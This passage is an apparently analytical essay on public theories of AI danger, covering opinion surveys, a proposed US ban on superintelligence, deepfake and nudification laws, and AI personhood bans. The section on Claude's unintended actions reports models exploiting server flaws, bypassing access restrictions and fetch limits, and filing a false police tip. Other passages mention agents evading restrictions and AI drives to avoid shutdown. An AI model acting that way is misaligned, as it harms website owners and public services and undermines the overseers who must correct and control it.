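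Another objection is that AI systems may not have stable aims of their own. A model that does whatever the current user wants could cause plenty of damage without planning to take over. This objection seems better than the first, but it gets weaker as companies sell agents that work alone for long periods, because such agents have to keep to a goal. Overall, the argument that AI will turn on its makers shows that control is not guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

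### Who believes it, and why others don't

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities put the statement to Americans that year, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. In that sample 31.2% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons into themes:

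| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will be under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement concerned how AI risk ranks against other dangers. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war, which the statement had invited, and others named climate change as more urgent. These people could still easily support a law on AI safety. Surprisingly few dismissed the fear as science fiction, given how often politicians and journalists do.

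Those who rejected the mechanism itself often relied on another folk theory. One respondent thought AI "will only do as programed", which is the rule-list view. Another worried more about governments using AI on their own people than about a rogue machine, which fits the bad-actors view. Several said that AI has no emotions or consciousness, so it would have no reason to take over. That is a good answer to Shelley's plot, in which the creature kills because it is miserable, but it doesn't address the claim about unintended aims.

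The "not yet" answers have probably aged worst. One person in 2023 felt reassured because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably.

The answers of the 59% who agreed are harder to interpret, because Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse their comments. Someone can fear extinction from AI because terrorists might use it to make a virus, without believing that AI will turn on its makers.

A newer survey comes closer to separating the claims. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 59.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should never be crossed". But only 28.9% agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and 26.5% that creating it is wrong regardless of the benefits. So at least 32.9% expected AI to cross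 such boundaries but did not agree that creating it is wrong regardless of the benefits. Perhaps they thought the benefits were worth it, or took "boundaries" to mean something like privacy.

More people, 69.5%, agreed that AI will have harmful unintended consequences. This is a much weaker claim than the alignment argument, since it covers everything from lost jobs to human extinction. 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", which hardly fits with fear of a machine that pursues its own aims. Some people must have agreed with both statements, because the two shares add up to more than 100%. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since a machine that follows orders exactly can still cause harm that the person who gave them didn't intend.

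### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The polling firm Bryson Gillette asked more directly about loss of control in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The firm interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. FLI is a nonprofit that campaigns on this issue and published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI, so it has an interest in finding that the public is worried.

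Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They then judged whether various risks were good reasons not to build it. Two-thirds (66%) said potential extinction was a good reason, and the same share said this about AI systems becoming impossible to control. For the less powerful "expert-level AI", 64% said that systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to build it, which is about as close as a short survey question gets to the alignment argument. However, people can consider a risk a good reason not to build something without thinking it likely.

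Thirty percent of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 64% said either that or that it should be developed only after someone had confirmed it could be controlled and made safe. Roughly half of that 64% would therefore accept superhuman AI in principle, so they don't share the strict Frankenstein view that no safeguard would be enough.

The survey also included a knowledge test. Respondents judged which of a list of things AI can already do, and Bryson Gillette divided them into high scorers (12 to 16 correct answers, 24% of the sample), moderate scorers (8 to 11, 61%) and low scorers (7 or fewer, 15%). These are some of their views on superhuman AI:

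| | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is a good reason not to build it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Loss of control is a good reason not to build it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Concentration of power is a good reason not to build it | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Solving major scientific problems is a good reason to build it | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to build it | 55% | 60% | 55% |

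People who did better on the test were much more likely to count the risks as reasons not to build, but at most slightly more likely to be swayed by the benefits. This result fits poorly with the view that fear of AI comes from ignorance.

But the test partly measured agreement with FLI, because it counted deceiving humans and acting to prevent a shutdown among the things AI can already do. Someone who believes AI can do both will score higher and also see more danger. These two items can't explain the whole gap, because the test had many others, but they probably widen it. The result also depends on what counts as knowledge. Unrestricted development was supported by 46% of people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert and 52% of those who work in AI or machine learning, compared with 39% of low scorers on the test.

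Low and high scorers also favoured different remedies. An immediate pause until safety is proven was among the three most popular approaches for low scorers. High scorers' first choice was regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, under which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it. More knowledgeable respondents seem to prefer licensing to a pause, though they didn't necessarily oppose one, since just under two-thirds of all respondents supported it.

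Both surveys predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. Support for drastic measures may well have grown since.

### Whether the fear crowds out present harms

Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination and fraud. The worry is reasonable, because attention is limited and the most common reason for disagreeing with the CAIS statement was that other things matter more. But experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, published in *PNAS* in 2025, count against it. Consistent with this, Bryson Gillette found that high scorers, the group most concerned about extinction, were the most likely to cite mass unemployment as a reason not to build expert-level AI (67%, against 53% of low scorers).

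Such studies do not test how these concerns compete for a legislature's time. A voter can worry about extinction and fraud at once, but a committee that spends a month on a superintelligence bill has a month less for a bill on hiring software. Sanders, at least, combines the two kinds of concern in the data centre bill, whose findings include both the demon and a prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

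### Remedies for a machine out of control

Anyone who thinks the danger lies in the machine itself will probably want a ban, because punishing the people who misuse it would not seem enough. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the US and the UK would prohibit superintelligent AI. The British one, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, would also restrict the precursors of superintelligence, according to MLex, but it is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government backing. Pinsent Masons quoted a British legislator who called such AI "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". In the US, Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

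A pause suits people who accept the claim about unintended aims but think researchers might solve the problem. It makes little sense for people who object to AI as overreach, because safety research wouldn't make a forbidden power permissible.

Off switches appeal to common sense. One person who disagreed with the CAIS statement couldn't see why a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". Usually it can, and for a weak system this is a good safeguard. The alignment argument explains why it may fail with a strong one. A system with a goal has a reason to keep running, and if it can copy itself to another computer, turning off the first one won't stop it. Keeping a human in charge has a similar weakness, because the human has to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents got around its restrictions.

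The same fear also motivates milder bills. Sherman's bill would fund research and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to monitor AI systems for goals of their own. The bill described in MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for loss of control and scheming, and recommend how to oversee them. The Stop Rogue AI Act, despite having the most alarming title of the three, would only have NIST publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

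### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the most drastic US bill, a ban on artificial superintelligence, on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office said the bill's purpose was to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The office blamed the makers for the danger it saw in the machines.

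In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) explains that the bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as any system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

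The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which, according to Stan, means any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the company would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

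The most contested part concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and one is enough to make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside a company. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
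- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations.

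Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw systems that already exist. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers automating it. If FLI's knowledge test is right that AI can already deceive humans, the bill would cover many current models for that trait alone.

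This criticism looks correct given the bill's wording. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but a company could hardly keep its best model through the pause if possessing it were a crime. The sponsors have a partial answer. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might keep a model by removing the forbidden ones. This would be difficult in practice, because a model's ability to do AI research is largely its ability to write code and design experiments, which customers pay for.

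The list is broad partly because the law has to act before a superintelligence exists, if people can't regain control of one afterward. It therefore has to rely on early signs of danger, which look much like the features of a useful system. Congress could narrow the list by requiring a measured level of each ability, but companies would then have a reason to keep their systems just below that level, or to make them score just below it in tests.

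Support for the bill doesn't depend only on whether someone worries about AI. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. The think tank ITIF (2026) objected to the whole idea because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families.

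President Trump sees a race with China in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The argument about unintended aims matters most here, because if it is right, the country that builds superintelligence first may not control it and would gain little by winning. But a country that pauses alone would give up its lead for no benefit if the argument is wrong. The bill tries to avoid the choice between racing and pausing alone by directing the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American pause would take effect whether or not they were reached.

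The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, had not become law by early December 2026, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), and thought some Republicans might support it. Its drafters would have to define that term, which, according to Reason, appears only once in the current bill, without a definition.

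## The view that only people with bad intentions make AI dangerous

Someone who holds the bad-actors view would think that a ban on superintelligent AI has the wrong target, and that the way to make AI safe is to catch the fraudsters, stalkers and hostile governments who misuse it. This theory is less dramatic than the Frankenstein view, and it fits many more of the laws already in force.

### Spoons, hammers and glitches

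The best description of the view comes from 25 long interviews with Americans that the FrameWorks Institute reported in 2021. The researchers asked about AI in policing, child welfare and health care, and were mostly interested in predictive algorithms, which use past data to forecast such things as where crime will happen.

Participants made two assumptions that together produce the bad-actors view. First, they assumed that technology is objective. They saw it as a product of science and numbers, more accurate and less biased than people, whose feelings distort their judgment. Second, they assumed that the technology industry means well. When participants described technology as a tool, they often compared computers and phones to spoons and hammers, which exist to make life easier and whose harms people blame on the user.

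These assumptions imply that harm is abnormal. Participants sometimes attributed it to "glitches and inaccuracies". They knew that errors in facial recognition and medical diagnosis could be fatal, but they treated each one as an exception in a system that was still better than a human. At other times, they blamed a person who had decided to misuse the technology.

The remedies they suggested fit this view. They wanted the government to watch for ill-intentioned users and check that companies weren't using AI unethically. They wanted experts, such as the technology's designers, to train everyone else to use it responsibly. They also expected the big technology companies to police themselves. Wanting companies both to regulate themselves and to answer to the government makes sense to someone who thinks that most companies are honest and a few are not.

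The view also made participants surprisingly relaxed about surveillance. If AI threatens only people who are up to no good, giving the police more of it simply helps them catch more of those people. Many participants pictured predictive AI as a kind of camera that would spot crime or child abuse as it happened. They approved of this, and hardly anyone mentioned Big Brother. One suggested implanting chips in at-risk children so that social workers could monitor them at all hours.

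Participants did expect AI to cause one kind of harm without anyone intending it. They thought it would divide rich and poor, because the rich would buy smart gadgets while the poor would get a machine in place of a nurse or a social worker. But when they talked about regulation, they used the view that bad actors make AI dangerous.

FrameWorks is not a neutral observer. It wrote the 2021 report for "advocates and activists", drew partly on 11 interviews with researchers and advocates to list what the public ought to understand, and called the public's different ways of thinking "obstacles". The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is mostly about messages that might change people's minds, and its aims include building support for AI regulation. It repeats the finding under the label "Bad actors, not rigged systems", in wording so close to the 2021 report's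 that it should probably not count as a second finding. The evidence that people think this way seems sound, but whether they are mistaken is a separate question, and an organisation that wants more regulation has a reason to say that they are.

### The case for blaming people

Courts have centuries of experience deciding whether a person meant to deceive, threaten or injure someone, but no comparable experience deciding whether a machine is dangerous in itself. The trouble over the definitions in the Sanders-Casar bill shows how hard it is to define that kind of danger in a statute. Congress also doesn't need to amend a fraud law when a better model comes out, because the law applies to a fraudster with a cloned voice just as it did to one with a forged letter.

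Misuse is also common. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a survey of state AI laws for the Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank, reports that tools from Elon Musk's company xAI produced about 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in 11 days. Presumably users asked for most of them. Readers of such stories will reasonably conclude that the danger comes from the people who use AI.

Banning an AI tool also takes it away from people who would use it harmlessly. An image editor that can make a fake nude of a classmate can also remove a stranger from a holiday photo, and a tool that finds security flaws in software is as useful to the people who fix them as to thieves. Punishing harmful uses instead takes nothing from honest users, because they never intended to cause harm.

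Finally, insisting on a human culprit stops people from avoiding responsibility by blaming the machine. Hayden notes that Utah and California have passed laws under which a company cannot escape liability for harm to consumers by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. These laws go further than the bad-actors view requires, since a company can be liable without intending harm, but like that view, they make it harder to blame the software.

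The case for relying on punishment is weakest where a single misuse could be catastrophic. Prison deters people who expect to be caught and who care about their own future, and it comes too late for the victims. That may be tolerable for fraud but not for an engineered pandemic. Someone can accept the bad-actors view and still want to restrict the tool, as most people do with explosives, because they doubt the police can find every bad actor in time.

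### Laws against deepfakes

A deepfake is AI-generated or altered material that shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't. The main US federal law on sexual deepfakes is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It bans publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real photographs or "digital forgeries". In the version the Senate passed, the heading of the criminal section refers to "intentional disclosure".

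According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the image. If it shows an adult, they must also prove that the defendant intended to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or that the image caused such harm. If it shows a minor, they must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

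The maximum penalty for publishing a fake nude is the same as for a real photograph, so Congress in effect treated AI as one more way to commit an offence that many states already had. People who hold the bad-actors view would recommend this approach. However, Congress did not require malice, so someone who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke may be guilty if the colleague is harmed by it.

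The Act also imposes duties on companies that have done nothing malicious. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. But the Act does not regulate how companies build image generators, or require the generators to refuse to make such images.

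The Take It Down Act passed easily, with unanimous consent in the Senate. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, a critical commentary, criticizes both chambers for approving it without amendment despite serious concerns about free speech and due process. Politicians who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy can agree to punish people who circulate fake nudes, and few want to be seen opposing that.

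According to Hayden, 38 states passed 82 laws on deepfakes between 2023 and 2025. Twenty-three states passed laws against AI-generated sexual images of children, and 22 made it a crime to create or distribute sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. Twenty-three regulated deepfakes in political advertising, usually by requiring a disclosure or banning them close to an election. In Minnesota, a candidate whose campaign breaks the rules has to give up the nomination or the office.

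Most of these laws apply to the person who makes or spreads the fake, but a few states also regulate the companies whose services that person uses. California holds platforms liable if they knowingly or recklessly help spread sexual deepfakes. Texas requires websites and AI apps to take them down after a reasonable request.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. An EU ban on them took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban was added to the AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

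The AI Act's new ban is broader than a criminal law against misuse because it covers the company that supplies a system as well as the people who use it. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the clause, which makes it illegal to market, supply or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

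Some of these companies are clearly bad actors. An app that exists only to undress people has no honest use, so its maker can't defend it as a neutral tool like a hammer. But the ban also affects general-purpose image generators. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such images, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. A company could therefore break the law just by doing too little to prevent misuse.

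The xAI images show why legislators might want this. Users may have asked for them, but xAI decided what its tools would produce, and Hayden reports that the company had required some staff to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual content. Musk said he was "not aware" of the images. Under a strict version of the bad-actors view, only the users would be responsible. Under the EU's approach, a company that can easily prevent thousands of offences has to do so, whatever its intentions.

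A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is far too soon to judge the law, but regulators can have as much trouble reaching an obscure website operator as the police have in finding an anonymous user.

### What a count of state laws can show

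Because so many laws punish misuse, American legislators may seem to hold the bad-actors view, and the figures at first appear to support this. Hayden, citing the tracking service MultiState, reports that state legislatures considered 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 136 (12%). Only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. In Hayden's own collection of 276 laws from 2023 to 2025, just 33 had rules specifically for the companies that develop AI or the organisations that use it.

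But the laws that leave AI companies alone are not all about bad actors. These are the subjects in Hayden's collection:

| Subject | States | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Government use, committees and task forces | 34 | 85 |
| Deepfakes | 38 | 82 |
| Consumer protection | 28 | 69 |
| Education | 30 | 46 |
| Budgets | 28 | 43 |
| Health care | 17 | 25 |
| Economic development | 14 | 20 |
| Contracts, personal rights and legal personhood | 8 | 17 |

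The counts by subject add up to more than 276 because some laws appear under several subjects. Deepfakes are the second most common subject, close behind a group that includes many AI study committees. A law that pays for a university's wildfire forecasting system or a tax credit for data centres contains no theory of what makes AI dangerous.

Even the deepfake laws are weak evidence of legislators' motives, because they may be the easiest to pass. Most states already had laws against child pornography and could add a few words about AI. AI companies employ lobbyists, unlike the people these laws punish. Hayden concedes that enactment reflects a variety of interests, some with more lobbying power than others. A legislator who wants to regulate OpenAI may vote for a deepfake bill because it is the only one with a chance of passing.

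We can check this against the bills legislators proposed, including those that failed. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), from the Public Utility Center, University of Florida, sorted that year's state bills by theme. Government use of AI came first with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection (113), transparency and labelling (91), and child safety (72). Deepfakes shared fifth place with facial recognition and other biometrics, at 64. That is about 6% of the roughly 1,000 bills considered, whereas deepfakes account for about 30% of the enacted laws in Hayden's collection.

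The two datasets cover different years and sort the laws differently. The Florida count probably puts some deepfake bills under child safety, which would make the real gap smaller. The gap suggests that deepfake bills are more likely to pass than other AI bills, but it is weaker evidence that legislators care about them most.

A count also gives Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covers high-risk decisions in many industries, the same weight as a short amendment to a criminal code. Hayden draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same collection, that Americans want AI companies to be liable for the harm their products cause. The Institute for Family Studies is arguing a case of its own, since the memo is a reply to White House complaints about a "patchwork" of state laws. But if one set of laws can support both readings, we can't tell from the numbers alone which theory the legislators had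 in mind.

### Biased results from accurate data

The bad-actors view is less able to explain harm that nobody intended. FrameWorks gives the example of a police force that uses arrest records to predict crime.

Suppose two districts have the same number of burglaries, but the police patrol the first twice as often and so make 20 arrests there and 10 in the second. A program that learns from these records will rate the first district as twice as dangerous. If the police respond by sending more patrols there, they will make more arrests, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. Residents of the first district will face more stops and searches than residents of the second, even though burglary is equally common in both.

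No one in this example has to be racist or dishonest. The error is in treating a record of where the police made arrests as a record of where people committed crimes. Participants in the FrameWorks interviews wanted "qualified specialists" to make sure that the data going into AI were accurate, but that check would not catch this error, because the officers recorded their arrests correctly. The error isn't a glitch either, because the program does what its designers asked.

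Defenders of the view can fairly reply that police officers had hunches about bad neighbourhoods long before they had computers, and that a program at least leaves a record someone can audit. The public may be right that the algorithm is often less biased than the person it replaces. This is a good reason not to ban such programs, but it doesn't help explain the harm. Someone who checks the audit only for bad intentions won't find any and will conclude that nothing is wrong.

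Texas prohibits the use of AI to discriminate against a protected group, but under its law a "disparate impact", meaning that a system affects one group worse than another, is not enough by itself to prove intent. This rule closely matches the bad-actors view. The residents of the first district would need evidence that somebody meant to discriminate.

Colorado's 2024 act gave both developers and users of high-risk systems a duty of care to reduce the risk of algorithmic discrimination, and required users to assess the impact of their systems. A company can breach this duty through carelessness, even without malice. This standard proved harder to put into practice. Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to rework the act so that it would not hamper new technology, and they postponed its enforcement to 30 June 2026. The Texas approach is easier for companies to comply with, but it would not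 cover most of the cases that worry FrameWorks.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

In the policing example, people still decide where to send the patrols. AI agents are a harder case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes things that its Claude models did on real websites during tests and everyday work inside the company:

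- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the US. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank. Claude had not seen anyone. We would clearly see bad intentions in a person who sent that message, but Anthropic's account mentions no such person.

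The cases are relevant here because harmful conduct occurred even though no user intended harm. Anthropic says they had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. They don't show that accidents do more damage than criminals, and they are probably far from showing it.

Someone with the bad-actors view could reply that Anthropic's staff were careless to give a model access to the live internet. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off that access for its internal evaluations. This reply has some merit. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it found errors in how it had set up its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests models, and that models had made use of those errors.

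However, carelessness is not a bad intention, so this reply replaces the bad-actors view rather than defending it. It also explains only half of what happened, because people left the gap but the model used it. Anthropic's response addressed both the gap and the model's behavior. The company built a monitor that detects a model's attempts to break out of a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, which would be unnecessary for a tool that cannot act on its own, such as a hammer.

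The comparison with hammers fails because a carpenter controls every blow, while someone who uses an AI agent gives it a goal and lets it choose the steps. A user with an innocent goal can therefore still end up with a false police report. This is true whether or not the agent has a mind or wishes of its own, and the separate argument that AI deserves no more rights than a hammer doesn't depend on it. If companies sell more agents that work for hours without supervision, users' intentions will explain less of what the agents do.

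### What AI experts believe about the off switch

Many people who work on AI also think of it as a tool. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers. It found that 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", and 35% agreed that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. But 51% expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

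The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to trust the off switch, think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and want advanced AI sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to disagree on all three points. Field did not ask respondents to rate the danger of misuse, so the tool cluster is not quite the same as the bad-actors view. But one respondent stated that view clearly, volunteering that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

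In Field's survey, 15% of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The term refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were also less likely to agree that future AIs will be mere tools (29%, compared with 41% of those who did not know it). This is the usual name for the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown.

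Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This is possible, but the survey can't establish it. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. About 25 respondents (23%) knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% of them who trusted the off switch may be only four people.

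The direction of causation is also unclear. Scalable oversight is a term from the safety literature, which people who already worry about losing control of AI are most likely to read. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, which also funded the survey, and they rejected the off switch almost unanimously.

In a small experiment, Field had respondents rate the same statements again after reading one of four short texts. Three contained warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions hardly changed. Familiarity with the arguments may still lead people who see AI as a tool to see it as an agent, but a few minutes' reading is apparently not enough, though a sample this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

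## The view that a machine can never be a person

The never-a-person view combines the belief that a made thing has no mind, however well it talks, with the belief that people must stay responsible for what it does. Cody Maynard, a Republican state representative in Oklahoma, seems to hold both. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes him as saying that AI is a man-made tool that "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", and that companies must not be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI".

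Whether a machine can have feelings and whether it can be legally liable are separate questions. The law can fine a corporation, which has no feelings, and it makes the owner pay when a dog, which does have feelings, bites someone. Someone who suspects that a chatbot can suffer may still insist that its maker answer for the damage it does. The European Parliament's idea of "electronic persons" was to make machines liable in their own name, and a person could support that while being sure that machines feel nothing.

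### What a legal person is

On the standard theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces this theory to the legal scholars Gray and Salmond. Corporations, cities and even ships qualify. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. If a bakery company can't pay for its flour, the supplier can sue the company but normally can't take the shareholders' houses. This protection encourages people to invest, but it also shows why someone might worry about giving a machine the same status.

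A rival theory, from the legal scholar Visa Kurki, treats personhood as a bundle of separate rights, duties and powers. A baby has only part of the bundle, since the law protects it from injury but can't prosecute it. American law once gave enslaved people nearly the opposite part, since courts punished them for crimes while the law treated them as property. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take the bundle idea furthest in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, proposing that societies give AI systems only those rights and responsibilities that solve a practical problem, without first deciding whether the systems are conscious. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes opinion as moving the other way, towards the idea that the reasons for considering AI personhood at all are reasons for full personhood, with fundamental rights.

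### The case for keeping machines out

A chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence that it has a mind. Language models learn from what people have written, and people often write about their feelings, so a model could talk convincingly about feelings without having any. Some scientists also think that consciousness requires a living body. Many religious believers reject machine personhood because of the doctrine of *imago dei*, which holds that only humans bear the image of God.

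In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) explains why a conservative might want to ban legal rights for AI even though nobody has granted any yet. American law traditionally reserved rights such as free speech for human beings, but it develops by analogy. A judge who is used to corporations having rights could eventually extend some of them to AI.

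The practical argument against legal personhood for machines is that it could leave victims without compensation. A machine can't go to prison, and it owns only what somebody gives it. If an AI agent could be a legal person, a company might set one up with a nearly empty bank account, let it do the risky work, and tell the victims to sue the agent. The law professor Sital Kalantry gave SAN the example of a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, its victims might be unable to hold the company that made it liable.

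People who fear that AI will escape control have their own reason to support a ban on AI personhood. Owning property and signing contracts would help a system that gathers resources to pursue its goals. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) opposes the bans but accepts this risk. It adds that if AI systems could vote, a company could create as many voters as it liked by copying one.

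### From orangutans to chatbots

Idaho passed the first of these laws in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and AI was not its main target. Liebman recounts that the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about a tree in Georgia that owned itself, an orangutan that had kept its Argentine legal personhood after moving to Florida, and a brothel in Houston, Texas, that was about to give its robots workers' rights. None of these stories was accurate. No judge had ruled on the tree, an Argentine appeal court had withdrawn the orangutan's status, and nobody seems to have suggested rights for the robots. Nichols also told senators that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it worried about personhood for farm animals.

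Her first draft of the Idaho bill denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which arguably included humans and corporations. A week later, she presented a version that said "nonhuman animals" and protected corporations.

Representative Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, got the idea from a constituent and at first "just laughed". He then read about environmentalists using personhood as what he called a weapon. His law forbids courts, agencies and the legislature itself to recognise personhood in eleven categories, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. North Dakota's sponsor, Cole Christensen, had a different concern. He told Bloomberg Law in *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) that groups like the World Economic Forum were pushing to "phase out Congress, phase out the state legislatures".

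Since 2025, most of the bills have focused on AI. The title of Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the reasons for that state's bill, including deaths linked to AI companions. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) reports Maynard's view that rights come from the Creator and that machines, which people build to serve them, must never gain the same standing as people. He also wanted to stop anyone from using AI to "avoid accountability under our laws". A companion bill on chatbots for minors addressed child safety. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026), he described the package as a defence of "constitutional principles, parental rights and basic human dignity".

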